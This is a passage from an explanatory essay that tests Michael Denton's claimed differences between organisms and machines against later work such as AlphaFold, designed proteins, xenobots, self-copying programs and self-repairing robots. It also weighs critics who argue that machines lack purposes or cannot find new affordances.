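Kurzweil's favorite evidence was his own work with genetic algorithms. An engineer writes each possible design as a string of bits, and the program scores every design in a simulation and uses the scores to select which to keep and combine. Kurzweil said the resulting designs look much like proteins as Denton describes them, with no obvious regularity or modules.

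A small example shows why this can succeed where improving one part at a time fails. Suppose a design has two parts, each with two versions, 0 and 1.

| First part | Second part | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |

The best version of each part depends on the other. An engineer who starts with two 0s and changes one part will see the score fall, and may give up. A genetic algorithm tests whole designs, so it can change both parts in the same generation and find the pair of 1s. This is a counterexample to Denton's claim that engineers work only from independent modules. Denton advised engineers to specify all the parts together, which Kurzweil called "sound advice" that he and other researchers already followed.

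It doesn't answer Kant's point about parts that form one another. In the example, the first part never acts on the second. A separate program makes both, copies them and selects which pairs survive, using a score the engineer chose. The finished design might be as tangled as a protein, but if one of its parts breaks, the others can't make a new one.

Organisms copy themselves, and nobody has to choose a score for them, because they succeed by surviving and leaving descendants. Kurzweil could object that organisms are also selected from outside, since the environment determines which of them survive, but this selection still doesn't require anyone to score or copy them. Thomas Ray had come closer to this process in the early 1990s with Tierra, a simulated world of short programs. The programs copied themselves and competed for computer time without any score from the programmer, but they did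 not build the computer they ran on.

Neural networks, another of Kurzweil's examples, come closer to Kant's description in a different way. Take a very small network that multiplies its input x by one connection strength, w<sub>1</sub>, and then by another, w<sub>2</sub>. Its output is y = w<sub>1</sub>w<sub>2</sub>x. If the correct answer is t and the error is ½(y − t)<sup>2</sup>, the standard training method changes the two strengths by

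Δw<sub>1</sub> = −η(y − t)w<sub>2</sub>x

Δw<sub>2</sub> = −η(y − t)w<sub>1</sub>x

where η is a small number that sets the size of each step. The change in w<sub>1</sub> depends on w<sub>2</sub>, and the change in w<sub>2</sub> depends on w<sub>1</sub>. In a large network, billions of strengths shape one another like this over the course of training. Kant's phrase "cause and effect of each other's form" describes this fairly well. But people still decide how many connections there are, supply the correct answers and write the training rule. No connection brings another into existence.

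Reciprocal formation therefore covers two different things: parts can shape one another, or they can make one another.

| | Parts need one another to work | Parts shape one another | Parts make one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | Yes | No | No |
| Design from a genetic algorithm | Yes | No | No |
| Neural network during training | Yes | Yes | No |
| Folding protein | Yes | Yes | No |
| Living cell | Yes | Yes | Yes |

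A protein, Denton's own example, ranks no higher than a neural network on this scale. It folds itself, but it doesn't make its own amino acids or join them into a chain. Other molecules in the cell do that, many of them proteins, so only the cell as a whole fits Kant's description of parts that produce one another. None of the working systems Kurzweil cited fits that description, so on this point Denton had found a real difference between organisms and the machines of 2002.

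Kurzweil admitted to ISCID that evolutionary algorithms and neural nets were "far from perfect models" of nature, but he expected them to get closer as researchers learned more about the brain. In the 2005 book he wrote that the most complex genetic algorithms used codes of tens of thousands of bits, compared with billions in the human genome, and that such methods would match the complexity of human intelligence in about two decades. But the program also has to test each design, and testing something as complicated as an animal is far harder than storing its genes.

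### Does thinking require the powers of a living thing?

Denton finally argues that if machines can't even replicate or heal themselves, they are hardly likely to manage conscious thought, which is a greater achievement. This doesn't follow from his earlier argument. He conceded that if organisms are like machines in every important respect, then machines can think. Showing that organisms differ from machines removes that reason for believing in thinking machines, but there could be others. A machine might think without being able to replicate or heal itself, just as airplanes fly without growing, healing or laying eggs as birds do.

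Denton needs a further premise that connects thought to the powers he lists. He might mean that nothing can have higher abilities, such as thought, without first having the lower ones. That is plainly false of the abilities people can measure. A mathematician can't regrow a leg, but a newt can. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2026 AI systems were solving famous open problems in mathematics, yet no such system can mend a cracked chip.

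A better version of the premise is that healing and thinking both come from the way living matter is organized. This is somewhat plausible, because the only minds anyone is sure about belong to organisms, and brains learn by physically remodeling their cells. But artificial neural networks also learn, and they do so without growing or healing, only by changing the numbers that describe their connections. So at least some of what brains achieve through living processes is possible without those processes, and Denton gives no reason to think the rest of intelligence is different.

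Consciousness is harder to test. Kurzweil insists that whether a machine can match human thought and whether it has inner experience are separate questions. He told ISCID that only an entity itself has access to its experience. He expected people to accept advanced machines as conscious, but called this "a political and psychological prediction". Denton could therefore still say that a machine lacked conscious thought, even if it passed every test of intelligence.

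Nothing in Denton's chapter shows that a mind needs the powers on his list. Those powers are also clearly not enough for a mind, since a bacterium replicates, repairs itself and consists of parts that make one another, yet few people believe that it thinks or feels.

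## Which of Denton's differences between organisms and machines have held up?

Denton was wrong about proteins but has so far been right about manufactured machines. Since 2002, researchers have learned to predict the shapes of most single proteins and to design new ones that work. But no factory-made machine can regrow a lost part or build a copy of itself from raw materials. AI systems have become very good at some kinds of intellectual work without being able to do either, which undermines the link Denton drew between living and thinking.

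### Predicting a protein's shape

Denton wrote that no one could work out a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. Computers have since done this for most single proteins, though not by modeling the forces between atoms, the method Kurzweil expected.

The AI company DeepMind did this with a program called AlphaFold. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, explain that simulating the physics had proved very hard even for medium-sized proteins, because it took too much computing and nobody had an accurate enough model of the forces. AlphaFold is instead a neural network that learned from protein structures biologists had already determined by experiment.

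AlphaFold first searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often makes a matching change in the other advantageous, so the two tend to evolve together. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98 percent of pairs that evolve together are close in space. The mutual dependence that Denton thought would defeat analysis therefore leaves clues to the protein's shape in the sequences.

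The network then estimates how each pair of amino acids is positioned. These estimates have to be consistent with one another, because the distances d between any three points i, j and k must satisfy

d<sub>ij</sub> ≤ d<sub>ik</sub> + d<sub>kj</sub>

AlphaFold's designers therefore arranged its calculations in triangles, so that the estimate for one side draws on the other two.

In the last stage, the network treats the amino acids as loose pieces that all start at the same point, and it moves them into position together. It can adjust every part at once because it may temporarily break the chain. AlphaFold then feeds the result back through the whole network several times to refine it. Denton had said that an organic whole must be specified "together in toto", and AlphaFold does something close to that. This supports his view of what the problem required, but it also shows that analysis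 could meet that requirement, which he had thought impossible.

AlphaFold proved its accuracy in 2020 at CASP, a contest held every two years in which teams predict structures that experimenters have not yet made public. The usual measure of error is

r.m.s.d. = √[(1/n) Σ |x<sub>i</sub> − y<sub>i</sub>|<sup>2</sup>]

where x<sub>i</sub> and y<sub>i</sub> are the predicted and measured positions of the central carbon atom in amino acid i, after a computer has laid one structure over the other. Jumper and colleagues left out the worst-fitting 5 percent of each protein. AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, or about a ten-billionth of a meter, while the next best method's was 2.8. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.

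*CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that the entrants in the 2024 contest, between them, predicted the overall fold of every individual protein. In *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025) think most predictions for single proteins now match experiments about as closely as experimental error allows.

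### Does AlphaFold work out the shape or remember it?

AlphaFold's weaknesses give Denton's view a little support. Jumper and colleagues found that its accuracy dropped substantially when it had fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It was also much weaker on proteins shaped mostly by contact with different proteins. Antibodies attached to their targets remain difficult for a similar reason, since the two have not evolved together and their sequences reveal little about how they fit. The contest's organizers, CASP (2026), call such complexes "a major failure area" for current methods.

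AlphaFold may, however, rely heavily on remembered structures. In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) altered the sequences of 200 proteins, choosing changes that should badly disrupt the structure. Even with 40 percent of the amino acids changed, AlphaFold 3 on average still predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. They compared each prediction with the program's own earlier one and did not make the altered proteins, so the test doesn't show how many predictions were wrong. But if the program had learned the physics of folding, its predictions should have changed more.

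Proteins that switch between two very different folds support the same conclusion. Lee and Porter estimate that these make up perhaps 4 or 5 percent of all proteins. In a test they describe, about 300,000 predictions found the second shape for only 35 percent of 92 such proteins, even though those shapes were already in AlphaFold's training data. When the second shape was not in the training data, the method succeeded for one of seven proteins.

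General-purpose AI systems also depend on stored knowledge. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that AI coding agents predicted protein structures reasonably well when they could search protein databases, but much less accurately when they could not.

Denton claimed that a protein's sequence could not reveal its structure at all. That claim is false, because AlphaFold regularly predicts a structure correctly even when nobody has determined a similar one. Denton could still say that AlphaFold infers new structures from known ones and has not learned to build them up from their parts. That fairly describes some of its successes, so predicting a protein's shape is not the same as explaining how it folds.

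### Designing new proteins

Denton also pointed out that nobody had designed a new functional protein of even 100 amino acids. A team led by Brian Kuhlman and David Baker at the University of Washington came close the next year with Top7, a 93-amino-acid protein with a fold never seen in nature.

The team started from a sketch of the fold. Because a protein's backbone and amino acids shape each other, a program alternated between them. It chose amino acids that would hold the sketched backbone together, adjusted the backbone to suit those amino acids, and repeated the two steps until they fitted each other. The team then made the protein, and its measured structure matched the design to within about 1.2 ångströms.

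Top7 had no function, so it didn't quite meet Denton's challenge, but later designed proteins did. In 2022 South Korea approved a COVID-19 vaccine based on a computer-designed protein particle. In 2023 Baker's group published LuxSit, an enzyme of 117 amino acids that makes a synthetic chemical glow. Its general shape resembles that of a family of natural proteins, but its sequence and the pocket that holds the chemical are new. In 2025 researchers reported using AI to design complete virus genomes that worked.

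Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the other half for predicting protein structures with AlphaFold.

Even AI systems that are not specialized for biology can now design proteins. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes models that design them by reasoning and writing code. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), a Japanese news report, a partner laboratory tested 322 small proteins the models had designed, and 35 attached to the intended targets. Specialized programs helped select which designs to test.

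Researchers choose the sequence of a designed protein, then usually put the matching gene into bacteria, which make the protein. The protein is therefore organic matter in a form that people chose, but it is neither an organism nor a machine in Denton's sense of something people assemble from separate parts.

### Xenobots

Xenobots are small clumps of living frog cells that researchers have shaped for a purpose. Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard reported in 2021 that some xenobots could replicate.

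The researchers took cells from early frog embryos. The cells stuck together in balls and grew tiny moving hairs, which let the balls swim. When placed in a dish of loose frog cells, the balls pushed some of those cells into piles. Within days, the larger piles developed into new swimming balls, which could sometimes make more in the same way. No known animal or plant reproduces by gathering separate cells and pressing them together. The process resembles von Neumann's idea of a machine that builds its copy from parts around it.

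The process usually stopped after a generation or two. The team then used a computer to search for better shapes in simulation and found a C-shaped parent that could keep the process going longer. Xenobots can also close wounds.

These are some of the powers on Denton's list, but all of them come from the frog cells. The researchers chose the shape and the surroundings and supplied the loose cells, which xenobots can't make. Xenobots don't eat, and live only for a limited time on the food stored in their cells. They are neither manufactured machines nor complete organisms. They show that engineers can redirect the powers of living matter, which is much easier than giving those powers to metal and silicon.

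### Programs that copy themselves

Self-copying programs existed before Denton's chapter, but Thomas Ray started his simulated world, Tierra, with one he wrote by hand. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues showed that such programs can also arise from random code.

The researchers filled a computer's memory with 131,072 random programs, each 64 characters long. In their main language, only 10 of the 256 possible characters were instructions. In each round, the computer joined programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program, and separated them again. A program could overwrite itself or its partner, and nothing scored or selected the results. In 40 percent of the runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. What such a program does looks like a chemical reaction:

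S + F → 2S

Here S is the self-copier and F is its partner, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call food because S overwrites it. S serves as instructions when it runs and as text when it copies itself, the same two roles that the description has in von Neumann's design.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mainly because programs changed themselves and one another. *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same Google team, weakened this explanation. It used a more direct test for self-copying that could detect the first self-copier before it spread. Interacting programs produced one after about 5 million programs, on average. Generating programs completely at random took 29 million, but random generation with a well-chosen mix of characters took only 94,000. Interactions were still necessary for a self-copier to spread.

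Whether self-copying programs arise also depends on the programming language. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tried SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction. The shortest self-copier they could write in it was 60 characters long, and none arose by chance even after billions of program runs.

These experiments show that replication can begin without anyone designing the first replicator, and that it doesn't require any special property of living matter. But the replicators, like the programs in Tierra, are software running on a computer that people built, rather than machines or organisms.

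### Robots that repair themselves

Everyone counts robots as machines, so they are the fairest test of Denton's list. Engineers have made some progress in giving robots each of the powers he lists.

Several of these robots get around damage without repairing it. In 2015 Antoine Cully, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and colleagues described a six-legged robot that could find a new way to walk within two minutes of damage to its legs. It tried out gaits from a large collection it had prepared in simulation. Other researchers have made soft robots from materials that rejoin after a cut, often with the help of heat, but these materials can't replace a missing piece.

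Modular robots can replace missing pieces if someone supplies new ones. In 2005 Hod Lipson's group at Cornell built a robot from four identical cubes that could assemble a copy of itself from more cubes. In 2025 Lipson's group, by then at Columbia, presented bar-shaped robots with magnetic ends that join to form larger ones. The larger robots can discard a failed bar and pick up another. One added a bar as a walking stick, which helped it travel downhill faster.

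In 2014, a Harvard team showed that robots can also assemble themselves into shapes without a central plan assigning each one a position. The team used 1,024 robots, each about the size of a coin. But people had made every robot, just as they had made Lipson's cubes and bars with their motors and batteries.

No manufactured machine yet rebuilds itself from a fragment, as a twig does when it grows into a tree. Von Neumann's design helps explain why this is hard. Nearly every living cell in a twig contains its own version of the constructor, copier, controller and description, so a small piece of the tree can hold everything needed to make the rest. A piece of a jumbo jet's wing contains none of these, so an engineer who wanted to make Denton's regrowing jet would have to put all four in every part, and nobody knows how to make them small enough except by using cells.

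| Case | What it can do | What it needs from outside | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed protein | Fold itself and do a chemical job | Cells, or material from them, to make it | Organic matter, neither machine nor organism |
| Xenobot | Swim, close wounds and gather cells into copies | Living frog cells | Living tissue, neither machine nor complete organism |
| Self-copying program | Copy itself into other memory | A working computer | Software, neither machine nor organism |
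| Modular robot | Replace parts and assemble copies | Finished modules | Machine |
| Twig | Grow into a whole tree | Water, minerals, air and light | Part of an organism |

### Designing organic forms and building machines

Designed proteins refute the claim in Denton's chapter that the parts of organic forms depend on one another too closely for engineers to design them. They don't refute his other claim, that machines lack the powers of organisms, because they are still chains of amino acids that usually come from living cells. On the evidence so far, people can design some organic forms and have them made from organic matter, but they can't make manufactured machines grow or heal as organisms do.

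The second claim is about what machines have done up to now. Denton wanted to go further and put organisms and machines in different categories of being. The cases since 2002 make that harder to believe, because each has some features of both. They suggest that the remaining gap has a lot to do with materials and manufacturing, though they don't prove that there is no boundary. Engineers can't yet make a machine as small and self-sufficient as a cell, but Denton's argument doesn't show that they never will.

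This gap matters to Kurzweil's forecast only if intelligence depends on abilities such as regrowth.

### Thinking without growing or healing

By late 2026, AI systems had proved major theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, even though these systems can't regrow or repair their own chips. That kind of intellectual work therefore doesn't require the powers on Denton's list.

Anyone with access to an AI system's files can copy them, but this doesn't rescue Denton's argument. If copying files counts as replication, machines could already replicate in 2002, and he was wrong to say that they couldn't. If it doesn't count, AI has proved theorems without replicating.

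A stronger objection is that these systems depend heavily on living things. People build the data centers and replace the chips that fail, and the models learned mathematics from what people had written. Machine intelligence might never have appeared without organisms that were already intelligent. But Denton's argument was about which powers a thing must have in order to think, not where its abilities came from. Mathematicians also learn from books that other people wrote, and nobody concludes that they can't think for themselves. An AI system would eventually stop working without human maintenance, but it can prove a theorem well before that happens.

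Mathematics is only one kind of intellectual work, and AI is still worse than people at others. But its known faults, such as settling for a first attempt, don't seem to come from lacking the abilities of living things, and nobody has given a reason to think that a model would do better if its chips could repair themselves.

None of this settles whether machines can be conscious, which Kurzweil also treats as a separate question from what they can do. Perhaps proving theorems doesn't require consciousness, or perhaps these systems are conscious without being alive. Someone who believes that only living things can be conscious can accept all the results in mathematics. But that person will need an argument about consciousness itself, because the inability to grow or heal has turned out to be a poor guide to what machines can do.

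## What do other critics say machines lack because they are not alive?

Other critics say that machines have no purposes of their own and can't recognize new opportunities the way living things do. They accept that organisms consist of ordinary matter obeying ordinary physical laws, so their argument doesn't rely on vitalism. Some even expect that people could build something with these abilities if they organized it like an organism.

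### Thomas Ray and digital evolution

Thomas Ray, the biologist who created the self-copying programs of Tierra, replied to Kurzweil in *Kurzweil's Turing Fallacy*, which appeared in the same 2002 collection as Denton's reply. Ray accepted that computers would someday match the brain's raw computing power, but he objected to the plan of copying the brain. It reminded him of early cinema, when people filmed plays with a camera set in front of the stage.

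Ray argued that the brain is a chemical organ. It sends neurotransmitters across precise gaps, hormones through the blood and nitric oxide gas through the surrounding tissue. Silicon behaves differently, so methods that suit one medium won't suit the other. His objection concerns materials rather than a life force, since he thought a copy in carbon chemistry might well work if someone could start it up and give it a body.

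Ray argues that familiar examples limit the imagination. He describes a world of silicon-brained robots who have never heard of carbon-based life. One of them brings in a flask of methane, ammonia, hydrogen, water and minerals and asks whether anyone could build a computer from it. The engineers might suggest molecular switches, but none of them would think of neurons, let alone the bodies and ecosystems that keep neurons alive. Ray thought people would find it just as hard to imagine digital intelligence. He proposed letting programs evolve on computers' spare processing time, so that people could look for useful ones, as their ancestors had found rice and chickens in nature. Such an intelligence would be alien to us and complement human abilities rather than duplicate them.

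Thomas Ray wasn't sure this would work. The programs that had evolved so far contained at most several thousand bits of genetic information, and he admitted that digital evolution might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than organic evolution.

Kurzweil called his reply *What Turing Fallacy?* He usually answered objections about materials by saying that engineers need to reproduce what the brain's chemistry accomplishes, not the molecules themselves. Watts's model of hearing, which ran on ordinary computers, supports this answer. Thomas Ray had also warned that satellites, chips and operating systems were already failing at alarming rates, and that software might never become complex enough for intelligence. Kurzweil answered in *The Singularity Is Near* that computers routinely landed airliners and monitored intensive-care patients, and almost never malfunctioned. He added, as he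 had told Lanier, that the most advanced AI would organize itself.

Today's AI came neither from copying the brain nor from evolution in the wild. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) report that simulations such as Tierra always get stuck at some level of complexity. Thomas Ray was also certain that machine intelligence would not resemble ours. Yet language models have learned from human writing, a route he didn't consider, to imitate people well enough to fool judges in short Turing tests. But their mix of abilities is still strange by human standards, so a machine can evidently talk like a person without having a person's kind of intelligence.

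### Whose purposes does a machine serve?

Daniel Nicholson, a philosopher who trained as a molecular biologist, thinks organisms and machines differ mainly in their purposes. In *Organisms ≠ Machines*, Nicholson (2013) argues that an organism has intrinsic purpose because it acts to keep itself in existence, while a machine has extrinsic purpose because it serves its maker or user. An elephant's heart pumps blood for the elephant's own good. The pump in an air conditioner helps the air conditioner work, but the benefit goes to whoever wants a cool room.

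A thermostat also seems to pursue a goal, but Nicholson says behavior isn't enough to show purpose. In the 18th century the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck that ate grain and later excreted. After his death, people who examined it found he had loaded it with fake excrement before each show. The duck matched a real duck's inputs and outputs without digesting anything.

Nicholson therefore looks at how a thing works inside. An organism constantly breaks down and replaces its own material, and the whole controls the parts. In an experiment from the 1940s, newt embryos with extra sets of chromosomes grew unusually large cells. Larger bricks would have made a chimney larger, but the newts' kidney ducts still came out the normal size, because one to three cells formed the wall instead of the usual three to five.

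He also argues that a thermostat still exists when it is switched off, whereas an organism that stops working falls apart. His claim about organisms is too strong, because fertility clinics freeze human embryos, which stops their metabolism, and some of these embryos have grown into healthy children decades later. But an active organism has to keep rebuilding itself, unlike a running computer.

These arguments do not require vitalism. In Jain's *Organisms or Machines?* (2016), when asked about robots like those in the *Terminator* films, Nicholson said he would call an artificial system alive if it could organize, produce, maintain and regenerate itself. He also does not share the views of Denton's publisher. He complains that biologists who call parts of the cell "molecular machines" are giving arguments to the intelligent design movement.

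Nicholson's paper is about biology, and he doesn't use it to attack Kurzweil. He wants biologists to stop treating the machine comparison as a theory of life, although he thinks it is a useful research tool. To reach a conclusion about AI, a critic would have to argue something like this:

1. Machines have no purposes of their own.
2. AI systems are machines in this sense.
3. General intelligence requires purposes of one's own.
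4. Therefore, AI systems can't have general intelligence.

The second premise is reasonable for today's systems, since people build, power and repair them. The third needs a separate defense. Jaeger (2023) comes close to giving one in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, where he argues that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves, and that algorithms can't. But Kurzweil's standard is only whether a machine can perform the tasks. An accountant who audits a stranger's company pursues someone else's goal, and that doesn't make the work any less intelligent. A critic could reply that the accountant learned to think by pursuing their own goals. That may be true of people, but it doesn't show that this is the only way to learn.

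### Are the critics describing old machines?

Josh Bongard and Michael Levin, two of the scientists who made xenobots, think this contrast is out of date. In *Living Things Are Not (20th Century) Machines* (2021), they agree that nobody can understand organisms just by studying their molecules, but they say that critics such as Nicholson compare living things with clocks and factory equipment. They define a machine more broadly, as a device built on rational principles that let people predict its behavior to some degree, and then go through the usual differences one by one.

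| Supposed difference | Bongard and Levin's reply | How far it answers Nicholson |
|---|---|---|
| People design machines, while organisms evolve | Evolutionary programs have produced robots, jet engines and xenobots | Not at all, since he says origin doesn't matter |
| Machines are independent, while organisms depend on one another | Software relies on layers of other software, and implants join machines to living brains | Only partly, since these parts don't produce one another |
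| Machines are predictable | Trained robots often do what people asked in ways nobody expected | Very little, since his case rests on purpose |
| Machines have fixed functions | AI systems acquire and change goals | Partly, but people still choose the training |
| Organisms have similar organization at many scales | This is still mostly true, but engineers could copy it | They concede the difference for now |

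They come closest to Nicholson's main point when they describe machines that make machines. Some 3D printers, they write, "print and assemble almost all of their own parts". This overstates what such printers can do. RepRap, the best known, printed many of its own plastic parts, but people supplied the motors and electronics and assembled it.

Levin's later essay, *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, rejects both sides of the argument. He says that calling something a machine is a proposal about which tools to use on it. For example, an orthopedic surgeon should treat your body as a mechanical device, but a psychotherapist shouldn't. He asks what the critics would say about a being made half of human cells and half of circuits. He also asks why only evolution should be able to make minds, when engineers can use the same trial and error and add deliberate design.

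That last question is hard for anyone who says that no artifact could think, but not for Nicholson, who already accepts that engineers might build something with intrinsic purpose. He would call the result an organism, while Bongard and Levin would call it a new kind of machine. The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest, and neither claims that anyone has built such a thing from nonliving parts.

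### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman do draw a conclusion about AI, and they cite Kurzweil among the people who expect human-level machines soon. They argue that no algorithm can achieve general intelligence, however fast the computer. Their argument depends on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an agent's surroundings present to it, given its goals. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. The argument runs roughly as follows:

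1. General intelligence includes the ability to find and use new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, because their number is indefinite and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only combine, or deduce things from, the categories and rules it already has.
4. An algorithm therefore can't find a truly new use.
5. It also can't tell which features of the world matter, because nothing matters to it. Only organisms have goals, since only they maintain themselves.

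The second premise comes from earlier work by Kauffman. In *Beyond Reductionism Twice* (2013), he lists some uses of a screwdriver, such as opening a can of paint or wedging a door. His list also includes tying it to a stick to make a fishing spear and renting out the spear for 5 percent of the catch. He concludes that no algorithm can list all the uses of a screwdriver or, in general, search for a new one.

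Roli and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that needs to open a coconut. Its only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. It could work out what to do if it knew three things: that the block has hard, sharp corners, that breakable things break when they hit such corners, and that coconuts are breakable. Without these facts, it can only move around at random. It might bump into the block and register that the block is hard and sharp, but it would have no way to tell that this matters and that being able to push the block to the left doesn't. If the solution takes several steps, the early ones may bring no measurable progress, so the robot can't learn by improving a score. If programmers supply the three facts, Roli and colleagues say, the robot hasn't discovered anything new.

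By that standard, people rarely discover anything new either. Someone who thinks of cracking a coconut on an engine block already knows that the block is hard and that coconuts break.

The argument also has a gap between its second and fourth premises. A machine that cannot list every use may still be able to find another one. Gödel's work in logic implies that no program can list all the truths of arithmetic without including falsehoods, yet programs regularly prove new truths. Roli and colleagues compare their argument to Gödel's and note that the truths a theory misses rarely matter in practice.

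In one sense, listing uses is easy. A program can generate every possible text of 100 characters from 26 letters and a space. There are

27<sup>100</sup> ≈ 10<sup>143</sup>

such texts, and they include every use of a screwdriver that anyone could describe in that space. Nearly all the rest are nonsense. The hard part is picking out the few that are worth trying, so the argument really depends on the fifth premise, about what matters. Jaeger and other colleagues concentrate on this problem in a later paper, *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024). They say that organisms live in a "large world" of vague and unfamiliar problems, while algorithms live in a "small world" where every problem is well defined.

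### Can AI agents find new uses?

Language models are a difficult case for this argument, because nobody gives them a list of objects and uses. They learn from text which continuations are likely, which helps them narrow an enormous number of possibilities to a few sensible ones. Roli and colleagues anticipated a similar reply, and say that the training data and the score that designers choose still implicitly define the program's world. But a person's senses and brain also set limits in advance. Unless the critics can say what a program would have to do to escape its predefined world, no result could count against their argument.

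Roli and colleagues also say that an AI system's actions depend entirely on its inputs and not on its own internal history. In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a commenter on LessWrong objects that a language model has plenty of internal history in the connection strengths it learned during training. The commenter is right if "history" means memory, but Roli and colleagues mean the history of a system that keeps remaking itself, which a language model doesn't have.

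*CreativityBench* (Qian, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to the coconut problem. It gave ten language models, most of them released in 2025, about 14,000 household problems. Each problem came with descriptions of several objects and their parts, and the model had to choose the object and part that would solve it. For example, the tip of a key can cut open a sealed box. On average, the models chose the right object 51 percent of the time and the right object and part 19 percent of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 14 percent and 2 percent, since each problem included 3 to 12 wrong objects and each object had about seven parts.

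The models were worse at finding rare uses than common ones, as the critics might expect. They also explored poorly. When GPT-5.2 had to ask for the descriptions one at a time, it usually answered after asking about two or three objects, and its score for choosing the right object and part fell from 14 to 8 percent.

Qian and colleagues took the test's answers from a database of about 157,000 uses, including many unconventional ones, that GPT-5.2 had written. GPT-5.2 then scored only 18 percent on the full test. An algorithm can therefore propose many unusual uses, though it may have read about many of them. The answer key records what an AI system judged to be the best solution rather than what worked when somebody tried it. A better test would use newly invented objects and let people check the solutions by hand.

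Mathematics provides stronger evidence against the critics. Roli and colleagues use mathematical discovery as an example of what algorithms can't do. They quote Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, comparing his work to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch, and they write that "the insight itself is not algorithmic". AI systems have since proved major theorems, so either an algorithm can have this kind of insight, or finding those proofs didn't require it. Roli and colleagues could now reply that mathematics is a small world, but that would make it a poor example of what algorithms can't do.

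Messy work supports the critics' argument better. In Epoch AI's tests, AI models had trouble picking out the most important findings, which looks like a problem with relevance. But the best score rose quickly, and that is hard to explain if algorithms can't judge relevance at all.

### Is the brain a computer?

The psychologist Robert Epstein disputes a different assumption, that the brain works by processing information. In "The Empty Brain", a 2016 essay for the magazine Aeon, he argues that people don't store words, images or memories as computers do. He had a student draw a dollar bill from memory and then again while looking at one. The first drawing was crude and the second was detailed. Epstein concluded that the student had no stored image to retrieve, but could partly relive seeing a bill because experience had changed the student's brain.

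The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit disagreed with Epstein in a blog post, *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer*. Epstein's drawings show that memory isn't like a photograph. But computers can also store a rough description of something without the details, so a crude drawing doesn't show that the brain stores nothing.

Epstein's other main example was a baseball player catching a fly ball. The player doesn't calculate where the ball will land, he said, but just keeps moving so that the ball stays in a constant visual relationship with its surroundings. The physicist Seville Chapman had worked out a simple rule of this kind in 1968. Suppose someone hits a ball straight toward a fielder who is already standing where it will land. Ignoring air resistance, the angle θ at which the fielder looks up at the ball satisfies

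tan θ = gt/2v

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since the hit and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore rises at a steady rate. If it rises faster and faster, the ball will land behind the fielder, who should run back. If its rise slows, the fielder should run forward.

Epstein was right that the fielder doesn't need to predict the ball's path. But the fielder's rule turns a measurement into an action, and a robot with a camera could follow it as a program. The example shows that a brain may use a simple algorithm where an engineer might have expected a complicated one. Even if Epstein were right about the brain, this would mainly undermine Kurzweil's plan to derive software from it, and AI developers have largely used other methods.

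### Life as computation

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google researcher whose team watched self-copying programs arise from random code, takes the opposite view from Epstein. His book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) argues that life itself is computational. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary for a talk on the book, he begins with von Neumann's idea that general computation is central to every living system.

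Agüera y Arcas argues that reproduction requires a computer, because von Neumann's self-copying machine has to follow instructions. Cells follow the instructions in DNA, so he regards them as literally computing. He explains intelligence as a consequence of life. He told Cashin-Garbutt (2025), in *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, that anything that copies itself in a changing world, especially one with other life in it, benefits from predicting what will happen. He concludes that evolution favors intelligence, and he isn't sure that life and intelligence are different.

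He therefore concludes that the "right" code is all it takes to create intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?*. He considers today's AI to be real intelligence, not an imitation.

The first step claims too much, because von Neumann found one way for a machine to copy itself but didn't show that every replicator must work that way. A strand of RNA can serve as a template for a matching strand without anything reading it as a program, so the earliest replicators may not have been general computers. Modern cells fit that description much better, but a cell also has to take in food and build its own membrane. Nicholson could agree that cells compute and still say that a data center lacks the other things that make cells alive.

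Agüera y Arcas has a better case against Roli and colleagues, who claim that organisms do some things no computer could. If cells run on ordinary chemistry, a large enough computer should be able to approximate that chemistry as closely as anyone likes, and Roli and colleagues don't identify any process in a cell that would prevent this. They argue that nobody can specify an organism's future behavior in advance, but they also accept that some programs can be predicted only by running them, so being unpredictable doesn't make something impossible to compute.

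Simulating every molecule in an organism would take far too much computation to be practical, and nobody knows how to write such a simulation. Agüera y Arcas's argument supports Kurzweil's belief that human-level machines are possible in principle, but it doesn't indicate when they might be built.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

These critics and their opponents disagree about what counts as a machine, whether general intelligence needs a self-maintaining body, and whether a simulation can have the properties it simulates.

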